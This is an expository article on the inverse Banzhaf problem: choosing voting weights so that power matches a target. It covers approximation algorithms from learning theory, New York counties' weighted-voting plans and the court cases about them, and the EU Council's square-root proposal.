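Most decisions need 50% of the votes, and some important ones need 85%. The United States has 16.49% of the votes. Petróczy found that it has 23.26% of the power at a threshold of 50%, but only 2.90% at 85%, which to two decimal places is the same as Japan, China and Germany each have. At some threshold between these two, its power must be close to its weight.

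To find the best threshold for all members, Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf indices at each whole percentage from 50% to 87%. The calculation used binary decision diagrams, which store a game compactly by merging voting situations that lead to the same results. The study then compared power with weight in four ways:

| Measure | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 58% |
| Sum of absolute differences | 59% |
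| Largest ratio between a member's power and weight, in either direction | 58% |
| Correlation between power and weight | 58% |

The ratio is useful because small members hardly affect the distances. A country with 0.03% of the votes could lose all its power without visibly changing the sum of differences, but the ratio would show it.

With a threshold of 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the power, 0.44 percentage points more than its share of the votes. Japan's power differs most from its weight, by a factor of 1.0272. Changing the threshold alone therefore removes nearly all of the mismatch between power and weight.

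For these weights, q* is 60.91%. (Petróczy's printed formula omits the squares, but this value is correct.) This is two to three percentage points above the best thresholds in the test, probably because the United States has so much more weight than any other member. Its weight is about three quarters of the square root of the sum of squared weights, but the derivation requires it to be much smaller than that root. Checking each threshold directly avoids the normal approximation and is practical even for 191 members.

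The change would make ordinary decisions harder to pass, because only 26% of all coalitions would win at 58%, compared with about half at 50%. If the new threshold also replaced the 85% rule, the United States would lose its veto over the most important decisions. Petróczy takes the existing weights as the intended distribution of power, so the calculation can't show whether those weights are fair.

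## Approximation algorithms with proved guarantees

Unlike the exact and step-by-step methods, some newer algorithms are both fast and provably accurate, as long as the target is equal or extremely close to the list of absolute Banzhaf indices of a weighted voting game.

Most approximation algorithms with proved guarantees for the inverse Banzhaf problem come from learning theory, which studies how a computer can infer a rule from examples. Learning theorists call the problem the Chow parameters problem. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2018) suggest in *The Inverse Shapley Value Problem* that "inverse Banzhaf problem" might be a better name.

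### The Chow parameters problem

The input is the n + 1 Chow parameters of an unknown linear threshold function f, possibly with small errors. The output should be weights and a threshold for a function that agrees with f on almost all coalitions. By Chow's theorem, the exact parameters identify f.

O'Donnell and Servedio's *The Chow Parameters Problem* traces the search for a fast method to electrical engineers around 1960, who wanted to know whether a single threshold component could replace a given circuit. The engineers compiled tables of weights for every possible set of Chow parameters with six, seven and eight inputs. Learning theorists came to the problem by imagining a learner who watches many random votes but sees only one voter's ballot each time. Such a learner can estimate only how often proposals pass and how often each voter is on the winning side, which is the same information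 as the Chow parameters. The paper also mentions the design of an EU voting rule with a square-root target.

This section uses two measures of how close two voting rules are. The disagreement between two rules is the fraction of coalitions that win under one and lose under the other. The Chow distance is the straight-line distance between their lists of Chow parameters. For example, majority rule among three voters and the game [3; 2, 1, 1] differ on only one of the eight coalitions, the one containing just the second and third voters, so their disagreement is 1/8. Each of the four Chow parameters differs by 1/4, so the Chow distance is 1/2.

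The Chow distance is at most twice the square root of the disagreement, so a small disagreement means a small Chow distance. The algorithms depend on the converse, that a small Chow distance means a small disagreement, which is much harder to prove.

O'Donnell and Servedio found the first fast algorithm with a guarantee. It singles out the most powerful voters, whose number depends only on the permitted disagreement ε, and gives every other voter its absolute index as its weight. The algorithm then tries all combinations of weights from a grid for the powerful voters, estimates each game's Chow parameters by sampling random votes, and keeps the game whose parameters are closest to the input. They proved that at least one of these games agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of the coalitions. This gives some theoretical support for using power as weights, at least for the lighter voters and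 when the target comes from a real game.

For a fixed ε, the running time grows only slightly faster than n². But trying all the combinations makes it doubly exponential in 1/ε. De and colleagues replaced this search with a much faster method, whose running time is about

$$n^2\cdot(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))},$$

where O(·) hides a constant factor. To get a sense of scale, set ε to 0.1, take logarithms to base 2 and replace all hidden constants with 1. The factor that depends on ε is then 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ for O'Donnell and Servedio's algorithm, a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. For the newer algorithm it is about 10¹¹. The real constants may be quite different, so these figures don't predict actual running times.

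### Close parameters imply close games

The algorithm of De and colleagues relies on a stronger form of Chow's theorem, under which a rule with almost the same parameters as f must agree with f on almost all inputs.

For games with small weights this follows from Chow's own argument. As before, let ℓ(x) = w·x − θ, where w·x is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let h be any other rule. The steps of Chow's proof give

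$$\mathbf E\big[|\ell(x)|\cdot|f(x)-h(x)|\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2+\theta^2}\;\cdot\;d,$$

where d is the Chow distance between f and h. If the weights are whole numbers, we can place θ halfway between two possible values of w·x, so that |ℓ(x)| is at least 1 for every coalition. The average of |f(x) − h(x)| is then no larger than the right-hand side, and the two rules nearly agree whenever d is small compared with 1 divided by the size of the weights.

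Some games need enormous weights. Johan Håstad constructed one with n voters that requires whole-number weights at least exponential in n log n. With weights this large, many coalitions may lie very close to the threshold relative to the size of the weights, and the inequality gives almost no information about them.

De and colleagues deal with this geometrically. They treat the coalitions as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with coordinates of 1 and −1. The equation w·x = θ describes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a plane, that separates f's winning coalitions from its losing ones. If h disagrees with f on a fraction ε of the corners, those that win under f and lose under h lie on one side of the hyperplane, and those that lose under f and win under h lie on the other. These two groups must be about the same size, because otherwise f̂(0) and ĥ(0) would differ noticeably.

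The difference between the coordinate sums of the corners in the two groups, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, equals the list of differences f̂(i) − ĥ(i). If enough of these corners are well away from the hyperplane, the sums differ clearly in the direction perpendicular to it, so the Chow distance can't be tiny.

Otherwise nearly all the disagreements lie very close to the hyperplane. De and colleagues prove that some other hyperplane then passes exactly through almost all of them. For example, weights of 100, 100 and 1 with θ = 0 describe majority rule. Four of the eight corners are only 0.007 from the hyperplane 100x₁ + 100x₂ + x₃ = 0, and all four lie exactly on x₁ + x₂ = 0.

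The argument then repeats inside the new hyperplane. Each round either finds a clear difference between the parameters or confines almost all the disagreements to a space with one fewer dimension. A flat space of n − j dimensions contains at most 2ⁿ⁻ʲ corners of the cube, so after about log₂(1/ε) rounds too few corners remain to hold the disagreements. Some round must therefore have found a clear difference.

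*Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs (and Algorithmic Applications)* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2018) lists the successive versions of this result. The table gives the Chow distance small enough to guarantee a disagreement of about ε. A tilde means the expression also omits logarithmic factors.

| Result | Sufficient Chow distance |
|---|---|
| Goldberg, 2006 | (ε/n)^O(log(n/ε) · log(1/ε)) |
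| Servedio, 2007 | 1 / (polynomial in n · 2^Õ(1/ε²)) |
| O'Donnell and Servedio | 2^−Õ(1/ε²) |
| De and colleagues | ε^O(log²(1/ε)) |

The last two bounds don't depend on the number of voters. The bound from De and colleagues was still the best known in 2018, and no proof can improve it beyond ε^O(log log(1/ε)). Diakonikolas and Kane extended the result to rules that also give weights to pairs or larger groups of voters, but their guarantee requires the parameters to match so closely that it has no practical use yet.

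### Building a rule by repeated correction

The remaining task is to find a rule with the right parameters. De and colleagues first look for a clipped linear rule,

$$h(x)=P(w_0+w\cdot x),$$

where P(a) equals a between −1 and 1, stays at 1 for anything larger and stays at −1 for anything smaller. Values in between can stand for a lottery. If h(x) is 0.2, for instance, the proposal passes with probability 0.6.

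The algorithm starts with all weights at zero. In each round it estimates the Chow parameters of h by sampling random votes and adds half of the remaining error to the weights:

$$w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i+\tfrac12\big(c_i-\hat h(i)\big)\quad\text{for } i=0,1,\dots,n,$$

where c₀, …, cₙ are the given parameters. Apart from the extra weight w₀, this is Leech's rule with λ = 1/2 and absolute indices instead of shares. The clipped rule also makes power vary continuously with the weights, which Leech's fixed-point argument had to assume.

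To prove that the corrections succeed, De and colleagues follow the quantity

$$E_t=\mathbf E\big[(f-h_t)^2\big]+2\,\mathbf E\big[(f-h_t)(h_t-h_t^{*})\big],$$

where hₜ is the clipped rule after t rounds and hₜ* is the same linear function before clipping. The first term measures how far the rule is from f, and the second accounts for what the clipping removes. Neither term is ever negative, and E₀ = 1. Suppose the given parameters are within ε of the true ones. Then every correction lowers Eₜ by at least 2ε² as long as the estimated parameters are still more than 4ε from the given ones. There can be at most 1/(2ε²) corrections, or 200 for ε = 0.05, however many voters there are. The final rule's parameters are within 6ε of those of f. The sampling takes most of the time, and the total is roughly n²/ε⁴ steps.

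The result becomes a voting rule in which a proposal passes if w₀ + w·x is zero or more and fails otherwise. Wherever this rule gives the wrong outcome, its error is 2 and the clipped rule's error was already at least 1, so the average error at most doubles.

The stronger form of Chow's theorem guarantees that the final game is close to f only if the clipped rule matches the parameters very precisely. This requirement is why the running time includes the factor (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)). For games with whole-number weights that grow polynomially with n, much less precision is enough, and the running time is polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

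The output also has moderate weights, which are whole numbers no larger than √n times a factor that depends only on ε. Even Håstad's game therefore has a close approximation with weights small enough to write into a treaty.

### The same method as a minimisation

Diakonikolas, Pavlou and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for the Inverse Semivalue Problem*, found a simpler way to describe and run this kind of algorithm. They explain it for a quota of half the total weight (θ = 0). The target is a list of absolute Banzhaf indices c = (c₁, …, cₙ), and the weights should minimise

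$$g(w)=\mathbf E\big[q(w\cdot x)\big]-w\cdot c,\qquad q(a)=\begin{cases}|a| & \text{if } |a|>1,\\[2pt] \tfrac12(1+a^2) & \text{if } |a|\le 1.\end{cases}$$

The function g is convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl and has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. The slope of q at a is the clipped value P(a). The slope of g in the direction of voter i's weight is therefore

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial w_i}=\mathbf E\big[P(w\cdot x)\,x_i\big]-c_i,$$

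which is the index that voter i has under the clipped rule minus the index that the designer wants. Walking downhill means raising the weights of voters with too little power and lowering those of voters with too much. Repeated correction is thus a downhill walk on a convex function.

The earlier formula K(w) = E[|w·x|] helps explain the choice of q. If c comes from a real game with no ties, K(w) − w·c is never negative, and it is zero for any weights that describe that game. But it is also zero when all the weights are zero, so minimising it might return that useless solution. Because q(a) is larger than |a| whenever |a| is less than 1, using q rules that solution out. The minimum of g is still zero, and only weights that describe the target game reach it.

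In majority rule among three voters, every absolute index is 1/2. If all three weights equal a, each voter's index under the clipped rule is (P(3a) + P(a))/4. At a = 0 the index is 0, so a step of size 1 raises each weight by 1/2. The index is then 0.375, and the next two steps raise the weights to 0.625 and 0.719. The weights then approach 1 and the index 1/2. The corresponding voting game is already majority rule after the first step.

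Computing the slope exactly is #P-hard, so Diakonikolas and colleagues estimate it from random votes. They stop when the estimate is small, because the slope equals the error in the indices. Finding a clipped rule whose indices are within Euclidean distance ε of the target takes about n²/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. To guarantee that the final voting game is close to the target game, they use the same result as De and colleagues, so the running time again includes a factor of (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)).

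The approach also works for other semivalues, but standard descent is slower for them because g can curve sharply in one direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid the slowdown by minimising g along that direction before each ordinary step.

### Tests on existing games

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the method on a laptop. Each run took 20,000 steps and estimated the slope at each step from 50 random votes. For the synthetic targets, they chose weights, computed the resulting indices with θ = 0, and gave the algorithm only the indices. The weights were random whole numbers, or grew exponentially or polynomially from voter to voter. The real targets came from existing voting bodies. The errors below are straight-line distances between the wanted and achieved absolute indices, averaged over ten runs.

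| Target | Voters | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic games | 30 | 0.005 |
| Synthetic games | 230 | 0.012 |
| EU Council, Treaty of Nice weights | 27 | 0.0069 |
| US Electoral College, 2000 election | 51 | 0.0075 |
| IMF, 2015 | 188 | 0.0166 |
| IMF, 2016 | 188 | 0.0282 |
| IMF, 2019 | 189 | 0.0159 |

The runs took about 1.7 seconds with 30 voters and 7.75 seconds with 390, excluding the time to measure the error. The clipped rule and the final voting game were almost equally far from the target, so the very high precision that the proof requires for the clipped rule seems unnecessary in these cases.

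Diakonikolas and colleagues estimated each error from random votes, using enough votes to come within 0.01 of the true value with 90% probability. Several of the averages in the table are smaller than that margin. The margin is cautious, since the typical sampling error with that many votes is only about 0.0025. The results show that the errors are small, but the estimates are too rough for close comparisons between targets.

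More importantly, every target came from an existing game, so an exact solution always existed. The experiments are a good test of whether the algorithm can recover a hidden game, but not of how it handles a target that no game meets. They also don't compare the algorithm with the methods of Leech or Aziz and colleagues on the same targets.

### Targets that no game meets

A designer usually starts from a principle such as the square-root rule, and can't know in advance whether any game meets the resulting target. De and colleagues allow only a very small error in the given parameters. With ε = 0.1 and the hidden constants again set to 1, the target must be within about 10⁻¹¹ of the parameters of a weighted game. Even the square-root target for the 27-member EU Council, which Kurz and Napel matched to within 5 × 10⁻⁷ in shares, might not be close enough. In their paper on the Shapley–Shubik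 index, De and colleagues also require a weighted game very close to the target, with a threshold not so extreme that nearly every proposal passes or nearly every proposal fails.

The 2012 paper has another guarantee, which starts from a complete rule instead of a list of indices. Suppose a council wants to replace a complicated rule with weights. If some weighted game disagrees with the old rule on a small fraction p of coalitions, the algorithm finds one whose disagreement is at most

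$$2^{-\Omega\left(\sqrt[3]{\log(1/p)}\right)}+\varepsilon,$$

where Ω hides a constant factor. This is a weak promise. With that constant set to 1, a p of 0.001 guarantees only a disagreement of about 0.22 plus ε.

### From absolute indices to shares

Designers also tend to specify shares of power, but these algorithms need absolute indices, and shares that add up to 1 can't simply take their place. For example, if the target is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the clipped rule with those weights never needs clipping and has exactly those indices. The slope of g is zero there, so the search stops. But if ties pass, the voting game with these weights and θ = 0 is [2; 2, 1, 1], and its absolute indices are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25.

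For any list of shares, the method likewise returns the target as the weights, with a quota of one half, when the search starts from zero. This can give a dominant voter far too much power. As with Kurz's integer program, the relaxed problem has a perfect solution that amounts to choosing a dictator at random.

To convert target shares into absolute indices, the designer has to multiply them by the total absolute power of all the voters, which isn't known until the game has been built. A lemma by O'Donnell and Servedio implies that if exactly half of the coalitions win, the squares of the absolute indices add up to at least 1/2, and they can't add up to more than 1. For target shares t₁, …, tₙ, let r = √(t₁² + … + tₙ²). The multiplier must then lie between 0.71/r and 1/r, and it should be close to 0.80/r if no voter dominates. A designer can try several values in this range and compare the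 resulting games.

Diakonikolas and colleagues state the problem with a fixed threshold θ but no fixed total weight. Unless θ is zero, the quota as a percentage of the votes can therefore change with the weights, which is awkward if a treaty has already fixed that percentage.

An error in the absolute indices can also look very different once it becomes an error in shares. Let e be the straight-line error and S the sum of the target's absolute indices. The absolute differences add up to at most √n·e, and dividing by S turns them into differences in shares. The achieved indices may have a different total, and correcting for that adds at most the same amount again. The distance in shares is therefore at most

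$$\frac{2\sqrt n\,e}{S}.$$

When the voters are nearly equal and the quota is one half, each absolute index is about √(2/(πn)). Their sum S is therefore about 0.8√n, and the bound is 2.5e regardless of the number of voters. For example, if the error e is 0.012 with 230 voters, the distance in shares is at most 0.03.

If one voter is close to being a dictator, S is about 1 and the bound is 2√n·e, which grows with the number of voters. Suppose the target is a dictatorship in a body of 101 voters, and the algorithm returns a game in which one voter has weight 31, the other 100 have weight 1 each, and the quota is 66 out of 131. The large voter's absolute index is 0.998 and each small voter's is 0.0006. The straight-line error is 0.0063, about as small as in the tests. But the small voters' indices total 0.06, so together they hold 5.7% of the power, and the distance from the target is 0.114.

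A high quota has a similar effect, because it makes every absolute index small. With the Treaty of Nice weights and a quota of 255 out of 345 votes, the 27 absolute indices add up to only about 0.4. The average error of 0.0069 in the EU test could therefore mean a distance of up to about 0.17 in shares. The true distance is probably well below that, but could be far larger than the 0.0006 obtained with square-root weights and the quota q*.

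After rounding the weights to whole numbers, a designer can avoid sampling error by computing the shares exactly, for example with Kakimura and Terai's method.

### When the target covers only some voters

A designer may care about the power of only a few members. Bennett, De and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices*. Their algorithm receives Chow parameters for only some voters of an unknown game. It must match those parameters to within an error ε, and may give the other voters any power. For fixed ε, its running time is polynomial in n, but it grows exponentially with a power of 1/ε. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial in n.

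The simplest case is a game in which no weight is large compared with the square root of the sum of squared weights. The absolute indices are then nearly proportional to the weights, with a known constant that depends on the threshold. Bennett and colleagues' algorithm divides each given index by this constant to get that voter's weight, then splits the remaining squared weight equally among the voters whose indices are not given. Because the threshold is unknown, the algorithm tries many values and keeps the game that best fits the given indices.

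For example, suppose ten members of a 100-member body should each have an absolute index of 0.12, and the quota is one half. If the weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1, the constant is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so each of the ten gets a weight of 0.15. Their squared weights sum to 0.226. This leaves 0.774 for the squared weights of the other 90 members, so each of them gets a weight of 0.093. In whole numbers, the ten could have 13 votes each and the others 8.

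If the weights decrease steeply over a long run of voters, the few heaviest voters decide almost every outcome, so the algorithm tries all games with that small number of voters. In the intermediate case, there are a few heavy voters and many light ones. The algorithm tries values from a grid for the heavy voters' weights and handles the light voters as before, except that the constant also depends on the heavy weights.

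This guarantee again assumes that the given indices come from some weighted game. The assumption is easier to satisfy when the designer specifies indices for only a few voters, because the other voters' indices can take any values the game produces.

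## Voting bodies designed to a power target

Some county boards in New York State have been solving the inverse Banzhaf problem for half a century, mostly by trial and error. They choose each town's votes so that its share of the power is close to its share of the population. Poland's government pressed for a square-root target in the EU Council, but the member states adopted a different rule.

### How New York's counties came to use the index

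Until the 1960s, many New York counties gave each town's supervisor one vote on the county board, whatever the town's size. Washington County's towns ranged from 426 to 11,012 people. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that seats in state legislatures must follow population, and New York's courts applied the same principle to counties. Several counties wanted to keep their towns as the units of government, so they proposed giving the supervisors of larger towns more votes. Washington County planned one vote for every 279 residents, with extra supervisors for towns entitled to more than 15 votes.

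In a 1965 article, Banzhaf argued that weighted voting plans can leave small towns with less power than their votes suggest, or with none. Chief Judge Fuld of New York's highest court turned this argument into a legal test in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967). Under the test, a representative's chance of casting the decisive vote must be roughly proportional to the population represented. A plan that gives 60% of the votes to a legislator representing 60% of the population would fail, because that legislator would have all the power under majority rule. A plan would also fail if a member representing 5% of the population could never be decisive.

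Fuld recognised that nobody can check this by looking at the weights. A county that wanted weighted voting therefore had to produce a computer analysis showing that its plan met the test. Washington County and Saratoga County had produced no such analysis, so the court rejected both plans and gave the boards 60 days to submit valid ones.

The court's target makes power proportional to population, not to its square root. By Penrose's argument, this favours the residents of large towns.

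### Nassau County's weights

Nassau County, on Long Island, was the hardest case because one town, Hempstead, had more than half of the population. Spatt (1993) recounts the history in the federal court ruling *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*. The board had six members, two from Hempstead and one from each of the other four municipalities. If Hempstead's votes were proportional to its population and a simple majority sufficed, its two supervisors could together pass anything.

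In 1972 a computer analyst tried more than 2,000 combinations of votes and quotas, according to *Franklin v. Krause*, the state court case that followed. The analyst gave 100 of them to the board's attorney, who forwarded about half a dozen. The board chose [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2]. Hempstead had 70 of the 130 votes, one short of the quota. The other municipalities' shares of power ranged from 3.5 percentage points below their population shares to 3.8 points above. A trial court struck the plan down because it denied a majority of the people a majority on the board, but the state's highest court upheld it in 1973. The US Supreme Court dismissed an appeal the next year, which counts as a decision on the merits.

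After the 1980 census the board adopted new weights, with a quota of 65 out of 108.

| Municipality | Population | Share of population | Votes | Swings | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (two supervisors) | 738,517 | 55.9% | 30 + 28 | 15 + 13 | 53.8% |
| Oyster Bay | 305,750 | 23.1% | 22 | 11 | 21.2% |
| North Hempstead | 218,624 | 16.5% | 15 | 9 | 17.3% |
| Long Beach | 34,073 | 2.6% | 7 | 3 | 5.8% |
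| Glen Cove | 24,618 | 1.9% | 6 | 1 | 1.9% |

The distance from the target is about 0.08, and Long Beach accounts for the largest part of it. Since the other members' swing counts are odd, Long Beach's had to be odd too. One swing would have given it about 1.9% of the power, and three gave it 5.8%.

The size of this error depends on the measure. Long Beach's power was only 3.2 percentage points above its share of the population, but 2.2 times that share. County officials quoted the differences in percentage points, and their opponents preferred the ratios. Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University whom the ruling calls Abrams, objected that Long Beach had three times Glen Cove's power with only 38% more people.

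Brams found another fault in decisions that needed a two-thirds majority, which the board set at 72 votes. At that quota, Oyster Bay and North Hempstead had nine swings each, although Oyster Bay had 40% more people. The board used the same weights for both kinds of decision, and weights chosen for one quota may not suit another.

### County plans today

In 2021, 16 of New York State's 57 counties outside New York City had boards of supervisors with weighted voting (LaVigne, Benjamin and colleagues, 2021). *County Redistricting and Weighted Voting Systems*, their presentation for county officials, advises that votes in proportion to population are not enough and that voting power must match population too.

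The counties' method has changed little since 1972. In *Ontario County Weighted Voting* (2022), the consultants Bezila, Mukherjee and Bishop wrote a program to compute the Banzhaf index and tried about a thousand combinations of votes. They chose one set of weights for simple majorities and another for two-thirds majorities, which avoids the mismatch that Brams found in Nassau. They did the same in *Livingston County Weighted Voting* (2022), where the new weights matched population better than those of 2010. A thousand trials cover a tiny part of the possible games, so better weights may well exist, but the counties only need a match that a court would accept.

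Livingston County has also published power shares in its laws. After the 1990 census, its Board of Supervisors listed each town's voting power next to its votes. The quota was 908 out of 1,814 votes. The largest town, Livonia, had 11.5% of the votes and 11.8% of the power, and the smallest, Ossian, had 1.43% of the votes and 1.39% of the power.

Genesee County's current weights come from the Genesee County Legislature's *Reapportionment of Weighted Voting Plans for the County of Genesee* (2022). It has nine districts with 200 votes in all. Ordinary decisions need 101 votes and some need 134. Counting the swings for both quotas gives these shares:

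| District | Votes | Share of votes | Share of power, quota 101 | Share of power, quota 134 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 15.5% | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| 2 and 5 (each) | 26 | 13.0% | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 25 | 12.5% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| 6 | 23 | 11.5% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| 8 and 9 (each) | 18 | 9.0% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 17 | 8.5% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 16 | 8.0% | 8.5% | 7.2% |

Each district's share of power is close to its share of the votes, but the quota affects it. When a decision needs two thirds of the votes, District 4 gains 1.7 percentage points of power and District 7 loses 1.6. The weights in the law come from a separate recalculation report, and the law lists neither populations nor power shares, so residents can't tell from the law alone how well power matches population.

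Alon and Edelman write that these counties redo the calculation after every census, but practice varies. Nicosia (2023) reported in *County takes another look at weighted voting* that Schoharie County's supervisors had last updated their votes in 2002, at one vote for every ten residents. Warren County's *Board of Supervisors weighted votes adjusted for census results* also describes votes based on population and does not mention power. In 2022, Cayuga County's legislature asked voters to replace weighted voting with eleven districts of nearly equal population, according to *Census realities for Cayuga County* (2022).

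### The federal rulings of 1993 and 1996

In *Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989), New York City used the Banzhaf index to defend a board on which every borough president had one vote. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence. Eight residents of Nassau County then challenged their county's voting weights.

Spatt ruled for the residents in 1993. He read *Morris* as a directive to elect legislators from districts of roughly equal population. He called Nassau's system incomprehensible to most citizens and objected that a quota of 65 left Hempstead's majority permanently underrepresented. He also measured the number of people per supervisor, ignoring the weights, and found a deviation of 156%. But any board with one supervisor per town does badly on that measure if the towns differ in population, however well the weights are chosen. Nassau later replaced the board with a legislature elected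 from districts of equal population.

Alon and Edelman point out that the ruling doesn't bind courts outside the Eastern District of New York. In the Northern District, McAvoy (1995), in *Roxbury Taxpayers v. Delaware County Bd. of Sup'rs*, treated it as persuasive rather than binding. But McAvoy also concluded that *Morris* cast doubt on plans built on the Banzhaf index, and upheld the weights of Delaware County's 19 towns because they were nearly proportional to population.

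The federal appeals court for New York agreed with the result. Kearse (1996), in *Roxbury Taxpayers Alliance v. Delaware County Board of Supervisors*, held that weighted voting is not unconstitutional in itself and that *Morris* had not involved weighted voting. This decision, unlike Spatt's, binds federal trial courts throughout the state. But the plaintiffs conceded that Delaware County's votes were proportional to population, so the court did not decide whether a county may depart from proportional votes to reach a power target.

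McAvoy praised Delaware's plan for relying on "real votes and real populations" instead of a theoretical model of coalitions. Its numbers suggest otherwise. The county used a different set of votes for each kind of majority, and the share of its largest town, Sidney, changed with the quota:

| Majority required | Quota, share of all votes | Sidney's votes | Sidney's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
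| Simple | 50.0% | 468 of 3,480 | 13.4% |
| Three fifths | 60.0% | 308 of 2,244 | 13.7% |
| Two thirds | 66.7% | 358 of 2,428 | 14.7% |

Sidney had 14.1% of the population, and votes proportional to population would have given it 14.1% of the votes in all three rows. To make power match population, a designer has to give a heavy voter a slightly smaller share of the votes than its share of the population when the quota is below q*, which is about 64% for these weights, and a slightly larger share when the quota is above q*. Sidney's vote shares follow this pattern. By a normal approximation with a correction for the small number of voters, Sidney had about 14.3% of the power under simple majority, compared with about 15% if votes had been proportional to population. The county had probably designed its weights to a Banzhaf target, but the court upheld them as an alternative to such a target.

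### The Jagiellonian compromise

In 2004, Słomczyński and Życzkowski proposed a voting system for the EU Council that combines square-root weights with the quota q*, at which power closely matches votes. It became known as the Jagiellonian compromise, after their university in Kraków.

The proposal came while governments were negotiating a European constitution. A group of European academics, including Machover, supported it in an open letter to the member states. Sweden had suggested square-root votes in the negotiations before the Treaty of Nice. Poland's government made the idea its main demand in 2007, under the slogan "the square root or death", and had some support from the Czech Republic.

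Poland stood to lose less ground to Germany under square-root weights than under a rule based directly on population. Under the Treaty of Nice it had 27 votes to Germany's 29, although Germany had more than twice as many people. Square-root weights would have given Germany about 1.5 times Poland's votes, while any rule based directly on population would give it more than twice Poland's weight.

The other governments kept the double majority of states and population, which became part of the Treaty of Lisbon and took effect in November 2014. Poland obtained only a delay, which let any member ask for a vote under the Nice rules until March 2017. Compared with a square-root target, the population requirement gives more power to the largest countries and the state requirement gives more to the smallest, so medium-sized countries such as Poland have less. But the double majority is easier to explain,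 because people can understand both conditions without knowing what a swing is.

### Coin flips and real votes

The main objection to Banzhaf targets is that the index treats votes as independent coin flips. In *Morris*, New York City's three citywide officials each had two votes on most matters and the five borough presidents each had one, although Brooklyn had 2.2 million people and Staten Island had 350,000. As McAvoy recounts, comparing the boroughs' populations gave a deviation of 132.9% from equal representation, while the city's Banzhaf calculation gave 30.8%.

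The Supreme Court rejected the calculation for two reasons. It considered the index unrealistic because it ignores party, race, past voting and how the board works from day to day. It also held that citizens are entitled to an equal share of representation whether or not anyone calculates their chance of deciding an outcome, a reason that would apply even to a perfectly realistic measure of power.

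Nassau's distribution of power can depend heavily on the coin-flip assumption. According to the plaintiffs in Spatt's case, the two Hempstead supervisors voted together most or all of the time. Banzhaf also said that Hempstead's power was not simply the sum of its supervisors' separate powers. If they always vote together, the game becomes [65; 58, 22, 15, 7, 6], and Hempstead has 14 of the 20 swings, or 70% of the power. Oyster Bay, North Hempstead and Long Beach have 10% each, and Glen Cove has none. The distance from the population target rises from 0.08 to 0.43.

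The assumption is just as doubtful for the citizens who elect the representatives. In 2004 Gelman, Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested it on American and European election results. If citizens voted by coin flips, the winner's margin as a share of the vote would shrink like 1/√N as the number of voters N grew, so elections would be much closer in large constituencies than in small ones. The actual margins depended far less on size, which suggests that a citizen's chance of being decisive falls more like 1/N than 1/√N.

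Gelman and colleagues concluded that votes in proportion to population are basically fair and that the square-root rule gives large constituencies too little power. Their finding undermines the case for the Jagiellonian compromise and supports New York's choice of population as the target. It does not support using the Banzhaf index to measure a supervisor's power.

Defenders of the index reply that a constitution should be judged without regard to present alliances. Fuld took this position in 1967, writing that the only criterion was a legislator's theoretical power and that differences in actual influence were acceptable. Felsenthal and Machover make the same point in their comparison with equality before the law. Voting rules may last for decades, through many changes of alliance. A board that adjusted its weights to current alliances would have to do so after every election, and a town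 could lose votes because its supervisor had joined the winning party.

This is a good reply when the alliances are temporary, but it is weaker for Hempstead's two supervisors, because the same voters elected both and would probably choose two allies whichever party was ahead. A designer can allow for that without predicting anyone's politics by also computing the power shares with the two supervisors treated as a single voter. The reply is weaker still as a defence of the square-root target, because the closeness of a constituency's elections is weakly linked to its size in many places, and this does not depend on any particular alliance.
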